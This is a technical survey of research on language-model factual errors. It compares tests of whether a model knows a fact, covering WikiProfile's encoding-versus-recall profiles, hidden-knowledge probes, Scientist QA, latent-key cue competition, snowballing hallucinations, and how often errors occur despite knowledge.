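The six-answer test and the rewording test can classify the same error differently. If Llama answered "eleven" to just one of 30 paraphrases, the pipers error would be both HK− and a semantic illusion.

If both tests started from the same plain prompt, some possible patterns of answers would receive these labels:

| Pattern of answers | Six-answer test | Rewording test |
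|---|---|---|
| Right all six times, wrong after an added instruction | HK+ | No error to label |
| Wrong all six times, right under one paraphrase | HK− | Semantic illusion |
| Wrong with greedy decoding, right in two of five samples | Set aside | Semantic illusion |
| Wrong all six times and under every paraphrase, with one "I don't know" | HK− | Expressed uncertainty |
| Wrong all six times and under every paraphrase, never hedged | HK− | Confabulation |

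HK+ errors and semantic illusions are both errors on facts that the model can apparently produce. No error in this table is both, because an HK+ error requires a right answer to the plain prompt and a semantic illusion requires a wrong one. The Greenland question would count as a semantic illusion only if the experimenter treated the prompt with the added instruction as the original and the plain prompt as the variation.

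The typical semantic illusion could hardly pass the six-answer test, which requires six right answers, because its greedy answer is already wrong. If each of the five samples had a 13% chance of being right, all five would be wrong about half the time, and the error would be labeled HK−. Otherwise, Simhi and colleagues would set the question aside. In practice HK− is probably more common, because repeating one wording tends to repeat the same mistake.

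Simhi and colleagues probably found some errors of this kind. They took 500 HK− errors for each model and dataset and added an instruction to be "entirely factual and precise". In the Truthful setting, between 1.6% and 2.4% of the answers became correct. Unless these were lucky guesses, the model could produce facts that the six-answer test had classed as unknown. Trying 30 paraphrases of each question would probably find more such facts, along with more lucky guesses.

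## Separating whether a fact is stored from whether it can be recalled

Rewording a question can help a model recall a fact, but a model may recall some facts only in the context where they appeared in its training data. Calderon and colleagues test for this by giving a model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the fact appears. They call a fact encoded if the model can then reproduce it, and known if the model can also answer ordinary questions about it without the text.

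### Grading questions and facts

Calderon and colleagues treat a fact as a statement linking a subject to an object, where the subject comes first in the source text. In their running example, the subject is the band Oasis and the object is the Boardwalk, the Manchester club where it played its first gig. The object is the answer to a direct question ("Where did Oasis play their first show?"), while the subject is the answer to a reverse question ("Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?").

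The model answers each question eight times at a temperature of 1. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then grades each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or other, where "other" covers refusals and irrelevant replies. If c responses are correct and i are incorrect, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

The grade for a question counts only responses that are clearly right or clearly wrong. If three responses are correct, one is incorrect and four are neither, the grade is 3/4, or 0.75. The model passes a question if the grade is above 0.5.

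Two tasks test whether a fact is encoded, and passing either is enough. In the first, the model continues the Wikipedia text, which stops just before the object. In the second, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence, because models trained for conversation don't always continue a text as expected.

The model counts as knowing the fact only if it correctly answers all four ordinary questions, two direct and two reverse. One question in each pair closely follows Wikipedia's wording, and the other is conversational.

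The researchers ask the ordinary questions both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They never allow thinking in the encoding tasks, since a model could use it to work out a fact that it had not stored. The results give five profiles:

| Profile | Reproduces the fact in its original context | Passes all four questions without thinking | Passes all four questions with thinking |
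|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |

In the last profile, a model hasn't stored the fact but might infer the right club from the facts that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands played in the 1990s. No profile covers facts that a model can answer questions about without thinking but fails to reproduce in context, because these made up less than 0.5% of facts for every model.

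### Building the benchmark

To apply the test, Calderon and colleagues built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts with ten questions each. The ten are the two encoding tasks, the four ordinary questions, and a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question. The multiple-choice versions test whether a model can recognise the answer when it is one of the options.

One fact comes from the article on Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The completion task gives the model the article's opening, which names the other three musicians, up to the words "along with bassist". The direct question is who the bassist was, and the reverse question is which band Paterson and the other three formed.

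Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the construction. It proposed 33,709 answers for completion tasks, drawn from the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages. It then rejected those that were ambiguous, easy to guess or likely to change over time, which left 12,031. The researchers kept 5,000 of these, balanced by topic and type of answer, and had Gemini write the questions. Gemini also answered each question using Google Search, and the researchers dropped a fact if any of its questions had several possible answers.

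About 2,200 facts remained. The researchers read the 237 on which each of four leading models had failed at least one question, and removed 43 as faulty. They also checked a sample of 50 facts on which three of the four models had failed, and found three errors. Faulty questions therefore explain few of the remaining failures, although the sample was small.

The study tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI, from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and collected more than four million responses. A second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of 4,160 responses.

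### Rare facts

Language models answer questions about obscure subjects badly, often because they fail to recall facts they have stored, although researchers have usually concluded that the facts were never stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Among encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones without thinking but only 63.3% of the rare ones. The recall gap was larger than the encoding gap in all 13 models except the three smallest Gemma models.

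Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of popular facts and recalled 84.6% of those, so it both encoded and recalled about 84% of popular facts. For rare facts, the rates were 94.5% and 63.3%, or about 60% overall, which leaves a gap of 24 percentage points. If Gemini had encoded rare facts as often as popular ones but still recalled 63.3% of them, the gap would have shrunk by only about three points. Most of its difficulty with rare facts on this benchmark therefore comes from recall.

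Rarity still affects storage. From popular to rare facts, encoding failures rose elevenfold, from 0.5% to 5.5%, while recall failures among encoded facts rose by a factor of less than 2.5, from 15.4% to 36.7%. The elevenfold figure is imprecise because 0.5% of a fifth of the benchmark is only about two facts. The encoding gap is small in percentage points because the model encodes almost every popular fact, so even a large relative increase in failures adds few points.

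### Reversed questions

Models that learn "A is B" often fail when asked what B is, a weakness called the reversal curse. This weakness also appears on WikiProfile, where GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%. Every other model except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reverse questions. The disadvantage disappeared in multiple choice, where nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones and the other four did about equally well on both.

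Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each option names a possible subject. A model that had stored the link from the band Oasis to the Boardwalk club, but not the reverse, could read "Oasis" among the options, follow the link and recognise the match.

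Some options are also easy to eliminate. For example, the reverse question about Love and Money mentions Friends Again, which is also one of the four choices. A model that cannot identify the right option but consistently picks the same one has at least a one-in-four chance of passing.

Further training can also affect recognition and recall differently. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that training a model on questions from a specialised domain cut its TriviaQA score from 65.0% to 44.0%, while its scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks held steady or rose slightly. This is consistent with the model still storing facts that it can no longer recall. However, the multiple-choice benchmarks cover different facts from TriviaQA, and TriviaQA was scored by exact match, so a change in how the model words its answers could explain some of the drop.

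In 104 statistical comparisons between Wikipedia-like and conversational wordings in WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall results. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that many wrong answers become right under some paraphrase, because two wordings can have the same overall success rate even if each elicits some facts that the other misses.

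### Clues in the original text

A paragraph of context could let a model infer a fact it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by having Gemini reject easy completions, but their instructions allow some that look guessable. One example of an acceptable completion describes a stadium in Athens that fell into disuse and, after refurbishment, hosted the opening and closing ceremonies of "the first modern Olympics". A model that knows where the first modern Games took place could fill in the answer without having read about the stadium.

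Guessing cannot explain most of the results for small models, since Gemma 3 1B reproduced only about 14% of the facts in context. It could matter more for large models, which know more related facts and draw better inferences. Researchers could measure how much guessing matters by testing models on Wikipedia passages about events that happened after the models were trained. The models could not have stored those facts, so their success rate would show how often they can guess correctly from context.

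A much smaller clue can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) started a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 open models and left out questions whose answer was a single token, since the clue would have been the whole answer. Giving the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three English benchmarks, depending on the model. Starting with a random token made every model less accurate.

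The first token can still reveal much of the answer. If a question asks for an ocean and the reply already begins with "Indian", the model can finish it with almost no stored knowledge. Sok and colleagues therefore don't treat a corrected error as proof that the fact was stored. They also compared the correct first token with a wrong one that belonged to the same type of answer and was about as probable beforehand. The models continued more confidently from the correct token, even when it was not among the first tokens they favoured. This is better evidence of storage than the corrections, because both tokens narrow the possible answers in a similar way. The completion tasks in WikiProfile have no equivalent control.

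### One success for storage, four for knowledge

The definitions also create a gap between encoding and knowing. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks, but as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving a right response to each of the six. With eight responses per question, and counting a tie as a failure, it would pass any given question about 59% of the time. It would therefore count as encoding the fact 83% of the time (1 − 0.41²) and as knowing it only 12% of the time (0.59⁴), even though the original context made no difference to its success rate.

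Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one successful reproduction is evidence of storage, whereas a model that really knows a fact should not depend on a particular wording or direction. Their main conclusions held when they replaced the 0.5 threshold with others, up to 0.99. But changing the threshold does not remove the asymmetry, because one pass is still enough for encoding and four are still necessary for knowledge.

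The four-question rule substantially affects GPT-5's measured recall. GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts and directly recalled 61.6%, or about 65% of those it encoded. It passed both direct questions for 82.9% of encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74%, so it passed at least one pair for about 92% (82.9 + 74 − 65). If passing either pair were enough, the share of encoded facts that GPT-5 fails to recall without thinking would fall from about 35% to 8%.

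Recall failures would still appear without the four-question rule. GPT-5 failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it had reproduced in context, and at least one of the two reverse questions for 26%. But a "recall failure" in a profile may be a fact that the model reliably gives in one direction. For example, someone who asks where Oasis first played and gets the right answer would not think the model had lost that fact.

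The encoding tasks also favour direct questions, since they test only whether the model can produce the object. Calderon and colleagues left out a reverse version because the surrounding text often contains the subject, which is frequently the page title. They found the same weakness on reverse questions when they included facts the models had not encoded, so the weakness did not come from selecting only encoded facts.

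Wikipedia is an unusually favourable source for this test. The researchers chose it because models had probably read it in training, and an article's opening paragraph is probably among the most widely copied text about its subject. GPT-5's 95% is therefore a poor guide to how many facts it has stored from technical manuals or local newspapers. For many such facts, researchers would not know which text to restore. If the model failed to reproduce a fact in one passage, that would be weak evidence of an encoding failure, because it might have learned the fact from another passage.

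### Right answers that the model never writes

All these tests require a model to write the right answer at least some of the time. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues instead measured whether a model's hidden states distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the model is given both. They paired each right answer with each wrong one and defined knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher, with knowledge being perfect if this happens in every pair.

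Three of the scores for ranking answers use only the model's output probabilities: the probability that the model writes the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked. The fourth comes from a probe that reads the model's hidden state for the question and answer together. If the probe ranks answers better than all three output scores, the researchers conclude that the model has hidden knowledge.

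They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, chosen because each has a single answer that is hard to guess. For every question, they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1, and added the listed answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding, pairing each right answer with a wrong one from the same model.

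The researchers asked Gemma which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's probability of writing each answer was highest for "BMW" and ranked only three pairs correctly. When the researchers asked Gemma whether each answer was correct, its probabilities ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly. In 1,000 samples, Gemma sometimes wrote "Volvo" but never "Volvo Buses".

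On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than the best one based on the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was better at judging proposed answers when asked.

Sampling alone would suggest complete ignorance on 56% of the questions, because none of the 1,000 samples was right. On about one in six of these, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the listed answer above every wrong candidate. This result matters most for labels of ignorance, because the six-answer test of Simhi and colleagues would almost certainly label the errors on these questions HK−. Drawing more samples would rarely change the label, since 1,000 samples would contain a right answer about 95% of the time if it had even a 0.3% chance of appearing.

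Whether those labels are wrong depends on what the probe detects. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a random ranking would seldom put the right answer first among so many wrong candidates. But the listed answer is always a real person or company, whereas some of the model's own samples may be invented or oddly worded. The probe might therefore be picking out answers that look genuine, even when the model hasn't stored the fact. The researchers could check this by adding a candidate that correctly answers a different question, such as the name of someone else's spouse, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

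In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a simple detector using ten features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states when tested on answers that models had generated themselves, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. *Inside-Out* is less exposed to the problem than studies that compare answers across questions. It compares answers to the same question, so a probe cannot succeed just by telling easy questions from hard ones, but it can still use differences in wording between the answers.

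Probes can also infer facts that the model has not stored. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model did in its written answers. The hidden states clearly contain useful information about the places or firms, but the linear model could estimate a region's unemployment rate from signs of its wealth or industry even if the language model had never stored the rate.

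Calderon and colleagues suggest another explanation for hidden knowledge, that the fact is stored but the model can recall it only in the right context. *Inside-Out* used only one wording of each question and did not supply any source text, so its results cannot settle whether this is right. If it is, the model should be able to fill in the name when completing a passage about the Volvo B58, even though it never gave that name when asked the question.

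Whether a model rarely gives the right answer or never does also matters for training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, can make it reliably recall facts that it rarely produced before. The method needs at least an occasional right answer to reward, and a question where all 1,000 samples are wrong provides none.

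## Knowing each fact but failing to use them together

The tests described so far check one fact at a time. A model that passes them can still give wrong answers to questions that require combining several facts.

### Choosing between two scientists

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* studies these errors with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions that each ask which of two scientists fits a description. Most of the description fits both, and a final statement rules one of them out. One question gives the choice of Edward Witten or Albert Einstein and describes a theoretical physicist, mathematician and university teacher who delivered the Josiah Willard Gibbs Lectureship and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society, but never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The answer is Witten, because Einstein received that prize.

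In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. The correct answers, "yes" for Einstein and "no" for Witten, rule out Einstein, the distractor, and confirm that Witten fits. A model that answers both questions correctly but still picks Einstein has apparently failed to use those facts.

One correct answer is always "yes" and the other is "no", so a model that says "yes" to everything cannot pass. But a model that guesses at random would pass a quarter of the time, so this test is easier to pass by luck than one that requires six right answers to an open question.

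To find scientists who are easy to confuse, the researchers removed the names from 9,090 profiles based on Wikipedia and kept the most similar pairs. Google's Gemini then wrote the descriptions, which may partly explain why Gemini made the fewest errors. When the prompt gave only the two names, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both profiles, six of the eight model configurations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

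The models can therefore do the elimination when they are given the facts. Without the profiles, they often fail to apply facts that they state correctly when asked directly. These failures made up more than a third of the errors in every configuration. Reasoning longer before answering cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, but barely helped GPT-5.2 and did not help Gemini.

The fact about the distractor seems to matter most. When a model got only one of the two separate questions right, it made more errors if it had missed the one about the distractor. This held in all eight configurations, although the gap was under two percentage points in one of them. The importance of this fact may also explain why models made fewer errors when the distractor was the more famous scientist. Facts about a famous person are easier to recall, which makes that person easier to rule out. A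 simple preference for famous names would produce the opposite pattern.

### Which cue decides the answer

A model can also respond to the wrong part of a question. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. The short distance is a strong cue for walking, and it outweighs the purpose of the trip.

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to factual questions. In its example, a model had to choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with an act called the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, although the second clue rules him out. Both men recorded for Warner Bros., but the model may link the label more strongly with Clapton.

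They call a learned association that a question can activate a "latent key". If q is the whole prompt, y an answer and k a key, the probability of the answer is

P(y | q) = Σₖ P(k | q) × P(y | q, k)

The first factor is the probability that the prompt activates key k, and the second is the probability of answer y once it has. Suppose the right key almost always leads to the right answer and the wrong key to the wrong one. The outcome then depends on which key the prompt activates:

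P(right | q) / P(wrong | q) ∝ [π(k_r) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | k_r) / P(x | k_w)]

Here k_r and k_w are the right and wrong keys, π is how common a key is in the training text, and x is the wording of the question. The last ratio compares how strongly that wording goes with each key in the training text. If the wrong key is four times as common but the wording goes twice as strongly with the right key, the odds of a right answer are 1/4 × 2 = 1/2 (taking the constant of proportionality as 1), so the model answers wrongly two-thirds of the time.

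The formula assumes that the text around the question favours neither key and that activation follows the statistics of the training text. Nobody can observe the keys, so Tong and colleagues tested the account's predictions.

One prediction is that a model can link a detail shared by two people more strongly to one of them. When Llama-3.1-8B described each scientist in a pair, it mentioned a given award, university or other keyword far more often for one than for the other. Tong and colleagues interpret this as an uneven link to a shared detail. But according to their appendix, they chose keywords that distinguish the two profiles. If only Einstein's profile lists the Nobel Prize, for example, a model that mentions the prize mainly for Einstein is describing the two scientists accurately.

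A training experiment by Tong and colleagues gives better evidence. They invented 50 pairs of people and trained three small models on sentences that linked certain institutions more often with one person than with the other. In the test, both people's biographies listed the same institution, so the institution could not identify the answer. Mentioning it in the question still shifted the models' preference towards the person it had appeared with more often in training. The shift grew with the imbalance in the training sentences in all nine runs, though it was almost nine times as large in one model as in another.

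They also looked for real questions in which one cue pointed to the right person and another to the wrong one, and found 91 that the model had originally got wrong. When they sampled new answers to the unchanged questions, 38% were right. Masking the cue for the wrong person raised this to 52%, and masking the cue for the right person lowered it to 15%. Masking a random phrase of the same length as the misleading cue left it at 38%. A single cue can therefore decide the answer, at least in questions chosen because they have strong opposing cues. Masking is not yet a remedy, because the experimenters had to know the right answer to decide which cue to mask.

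### Four kinds of error

The same formula gives four error regimes, which differ in which probability is wrong. To sort errors on Scientist QA, Tong and colleagues asked the model about the deciding facts separately and measured how much probability it gave to the true versions. They then sampled six new answers to the original question.

| Regime | What goes wrong | Probability of the true facts | Wrong answers in six | Share of all errors | Share of errors on questions with known facts |
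|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | Even the right key leaves the answer open | 0.25 to 0.75 | Any number | 43% | 15% |
| Wrong association | The right key leads to a wrong answer | Below 0.25 | Any number | 5% | 0% |
| Wrong cue chosen | The model knows the facts but the wrong key is stronger | Above 0.75 | Five or six | 35% | 57% |
| Unstable choice | The model knows the facts but the keys are about equally strong | Above 0.75 | Two to four | 15% | 26% |

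The remaining 2% in each column are errors that the model repeated at most once. The last column covers questions for which the model had already shown on one test that it knew the deciding facts. On the stricter probability test, about one in seven of the errors in that column still counts as missing knowledge, so the two tests disagree fairly often.

The label "wrong cue chosen" is also assigned by elimination. It requires known facts and a persistent error, but the sorting procedure never removes a cue to see whether the answer changes, so a model that regularly overlooked the word "never" would receive the same label.

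### Detecting a wrong cue by removing it

Keyword perturbation removes cues from the prompt. Tong and colleagues' detector measures how strongly the model favors its answer over an alternative. It masks each pair of adjacent words in the prompt in turn and records how this preference changes. It then deletes the most influential pair and repeats the process on the remaining text.

If a misleading cue caused a wrong answer, deleting that cue should let the right one determine the answer. In one error, the model ranked Peter Higgs above Stephen Hawking, and deleting a phrase about an honorary doctorate reversed the ranking. Deleting the main support for a correct answer should leave no clear top answer, and doing so for one about Shinya Yamanaka produced almost a tie.

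A classifier trained on these changes and on hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.910 on Scientist QA questions whose facts Llama knew, and 0.794 on the full set. Tong and colleagues expected this difference because wrong-cue errors are more common in the first group. But the classifier did even better on TriviaQA, at 0.949, where they counted only 11% of errors as wrong-cue errors, so it must be detecting more than wrong cues.

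Much of the signal also comes from unperturbed hidden states. On the questions with known facts, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894 with those states alone and 0.910 with perturbation added. Perturbation helped more when the researchers applied the trained classifier to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, raising the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for a Qwen model.

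### When an early mistake leads to more

The model's own words can also mislead it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly said no. Zhang and colleagues call the false factorisation a snowballed hallucination, because the model made the claim to support an earlier mistake and could recognise it as false on its own. (The Snowballing prompts of Simhi and colleagues share the name, but there the experimenter supplies the false answers.)

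Zhang and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models usually answered "yes" or "no" before doing any visible reasoning. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. When asked in new conversations about the false claims they had made to support their wrong answers, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

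Their explanation has two parts. Testing a large number for primality takes more sequential steps than a model can perform while computing one token, so its first word is partly a guess. That word stays in the text, and the model continues consistently with it. The theory behind the first part covers only sufficiently hard inputs, so errors on numbers below 20,000 are plausible but not proven unavoidable. The recognition test also has a weakness, because the right reply to every question about a proposed factor of a prime is "no", and a model inclined to say "no" could pass without checking. ChatGPT rejected only 37% of its false factorisations, so it had no such habit, but GPT-4 rejected 93%, so the habit remains a possible explanation for its results.

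Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions cut the error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But in the version that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still got more than half the questions wrong with this instruction when each question combined three problems, such as checking three numbers at once. Sampling at higher temperatures did not solve the problem either.

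Later work links snowballing to the competition between cues. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that a false premise or a series of wrong answers strengthens the model's association with further wrong output. On this view, when a model starts its reply with "no" to the question of whether 9677 is prime, the "no" acts as a cue for a factorisation.

The false claim can also come before the wrong answer. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) asked reasoning models whether the points in a network could be coloured so that no two linked points matched. Some models invented links and then wrongly concluded that no such colouring existed. In one set-up, 33 of 39 such wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1 would have been right if the invented links had been real. In another, this was true of only 17 of 143 such answers from Grok 3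 Mini. Writing out the reasoning first does not prevent this kind of error, because the error starts in the reasoning.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in long answers from Qwen3 models. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed another unsupported claim, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in a larger one. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster, but the ratio is higher partly because the larger model had a lower baseline. After a supported claim, 74% of the smallest model's claims were unsupported, compared with 29% of the larger model's. Multiplying these rates by the two factors gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim, so the larger model was more reliable in both situations. Neighbouring claims may also go wrong together because they concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti reduced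 this problem, but did not remove it, by comparing claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported ones.

Early commitment may also matter for ordinary factual questions. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) reports that in 16% to 47% of instruction-trained models' hallucinations, the right answer still had a probability of at least 0.2 when the model committed to a wrong one. This share rose with model size. A probability of 0.2 could reflect partial knowledge or a guess among a few candidates, so it does not establish that the model had learned the fact.

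### Whether these are errors despite knowledge

An error counts as HK+ only if the model passes a test of whether it knows the right answer, but Scientist QA tests only whether it knows the premises. No model could have stored the fact that the description fits Witten, because Gemini wrote the description for the benchmark. If a model chose Einstein six times out of six, Simhi and colleagues' test would label the error HK−, even if the model knew who had won the Nobel Prize.

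That label would suggest the wrong remedy, since the model does not lack a fact. This is a good argument for grouping the error with HK+, especially when the missing step is as short as ruling out one of two people. The argument gets weaker as the reasoning gets longer. Someone can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing whether 9677 is prime, and if knowing the premises were enough, almost every mistake in mathematics would count as an error despite knowledge.

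A snowballed reply can contain both cases. When GPT-4 began with "no", it failed to work out an answer it may never have known. Its claim that 13 divides 9677 is much closer to a hallucination despite knowledge (HK+), because GPT-4 answered correctly when asked about that claim alone.

Asking the whole question again with room to reason tests more directly whether the model can reach the conclusion. Claude made 699 errors on Scientist QA with little reasoning and 182 with more, so at least 517 of the original errors (74%) were corrected without outside information. Some of these corrections may be lucky switches between two options. For the rest, Claude could reach the answer from information it already had, which resembles the profile that Calderon and colleagues call inference without encoding.

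## How often each kind of error occurs

Depending on the study, errors despite knowledge make up from about one in twenty to more than four in five of a model's errors. Much of the disagreement arises because studies use different denominators. Some report what share of the questions a model knows the answer to it gets wrong, while others report what share of its wrong answers concern facts it knows.

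A model can have a low error rate on questions when it knows the relevant facts, and those errors can still be a large share of all its errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports both the rate and the share for Scientist QA, its benchmark of questions about pairs of similar scientists. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, with little reasoning, knew both deciding facts, it got only 2.0% of the questions wrong, the lowest rate of the eight configurations. Those errors still made up 78% of all its errors, the second-highest share, because Gemini knew both facts for 97% of the questions and so had few chances to make any other kind of error.

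### Wrong answers to known questions

Simhi and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. *HACK* excluded the Snowballing prompts, which contain false answers, and the rates there were 3.7% to 13.9%.

| Model | TriviaQA, four settings without false answers | TriviaQA, Snowballing | Natural Questions, four settings without false answers | Natural Questions, Snowballing |
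|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7–4.2% | 15.9% | 7.1–9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8–6.2% | 10.6% | 10.6–13.9% | 15.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.9–6.4% | 18.3% | 9.2–12.5% | 21.8% |

The four milder settings produced similar error rates. Llama got 5.2% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong after an everyday request and 6.2% after the Alice-Bob story, which pushes it toward wrong answers. False sample answers raised error rates much more, nearly quadrupling Gemma's on TriviaQA. Gemma had the lowest rate in every milder setting but the highest of all on Natural Questions after false sample answers, so a ranking of models under one prompt may not hold under another.

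In the milder settings, each model's rate was about twice as high on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA. One likely reason is that the models knew the Natural Questions answers less firmly. For every 100 TriviaQA questions that Llama passed, it answered about five others correctly only some of the time, compared with about 16 for Natural Questions. Because more Natural Questions items fell just short of passing, more of those that passed probably did so narrowly.

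The rate also depends on how many prompts researchers try. The plain prompt produces no HK+ errors, because a question counts as known only if the model answers it correctly with that prompt. If two other settings each produce n errors, and the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of errors is J, together they produce 2n/(1 + J) different errors. The similarities between settings in *HACK* were 0.29 to 0.47, so adding a second setting would raise the number of known questions that a model gets wrong at least once by 36% to 55%. For example, a rate of 5% for each setting would become about 7% or 8% for the pair.

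### Converting the rate into a share of errors

The share of errors that occur despite knowledge also depends on how many questions the model doesn't know:

HK+ share of errors = (K × h) / (K × h + U)

K is the share of all questions whose answers the model knows, h is the fraction of these questions it gets wrong under the changed prompt, and U is the share of all questions it never answers correctly.

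In the Truthful setting, Llama knows the answers to 66.0% of TriviaQA questions but hallucinates on 5.32% of those, so errors despite knowledge (HK+) occur on 3.5% of all questions. It doesn't know the answers to another 30.6%, which count as errors from ignorance (HK−), so about a tenth of all errors are HK+. On Natural Questions, Llama knows the answers to 30.8% of questions, hallucinates on 11.86% of those, and doesn't know the answers to 64.4%. HK+ errors therefore occur on 3.7% of all questions and make up about a twentieth of errors. The raw counts give the same shares, with 842 HK+ and 7,356 HK− errors on TriviaQA, and 835 HK+ and 14,739 HK− errors on Natural Questions.

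Llama was therefore more than twice as likely to get a question wrong on Natural Questions when it knew the answer, but those errors made up only half as large a share of its total errors. It knew far fewer of the answers, so errors from ignorance far outnumbered the rest.

The other two models give similar results. Without false answers in the prompt, HK+ errors make up 8% to 12% of the total on TriviaQA and 4% to 6% on Natural Questions. With Snowballing, they make up 19% to 27% on TriviaQA and 7% to 12% on Natural Questions.

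The formula leaves out the questions that a model answered correctly between one and five times. Suppose Llama got all of these wrong in the Truthful setting. The HK+ share would rise to 18% on TriviaQA and 12% on Natural Questions if they all counted as errors despite knowledge, and would be 9% and 5% if they all counted as ignorance. Simhi and colleagues' decision to exclude these questions therefore affects the HK+ share, but HK+ errors would be a minority in either case.

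HK+ errors could easily make up the majority of a model's errors if it knew more, even if its error rate on known questions stayed the same. For example, if a model knew the answers to 95% of the questions, always got the other 5% wrong, and made mistakes on known questions at Llama's TriviaQA rate of 5.32%, about half of its errors would be HK+. This effect alone may explain part of the difference between small and large models in the published figures.

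### Why other studies report larger shares

| Source | Model | Questions | What counts as having the knowledge | Share of errors despite knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simhi and colleagues, Truthful setting | Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | Six right answers out of six | 10% |
| Simhi and colleagues, Truthful setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | Six right answers out of six | 5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | TriviaQA and SimpleQA | One right answer under any condition | 62% |
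| Calderon and colleagues | GPT-5.2 with thinking | WikiProfile | Reproducing the fact in its original context | 72% |
| *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little reasoning | Scientist QA | Answering correctly about both deciding facts | 61% |

The choice of model explains little of the gap between 10% and 62%, because both groups tested a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. Their tests for knowledge differ much more. In the Truthful setting, an error counts as HK+ if the model answers correctly six times out of six with one other prompt, the plain one. Kim and colleagues had up to 150 conditions for each question and required only one right answer. Requiring a success rate above the median, which was 13% for Llama and 17% for Gemma, would roughly halve the 62%.

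The 62% may also partly reflect which questions Kim and colleagues included. They describe the questions as a controlled dataset that covers correct answers, expressed uncertainty and both kinds of hallucination, so the figure is not an estimate for trivia questions in general.

Refusals have a large effect too. Faghih and colleagues also accept a single right answer, but Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer nearly all of their SimpleQA questions, and rewording corrected only 1.7% of the questions it had missed. Kim and colleagues' main instructions did not mention the option of declining, and only 2% of the errors ended up as expressed uncertainty.

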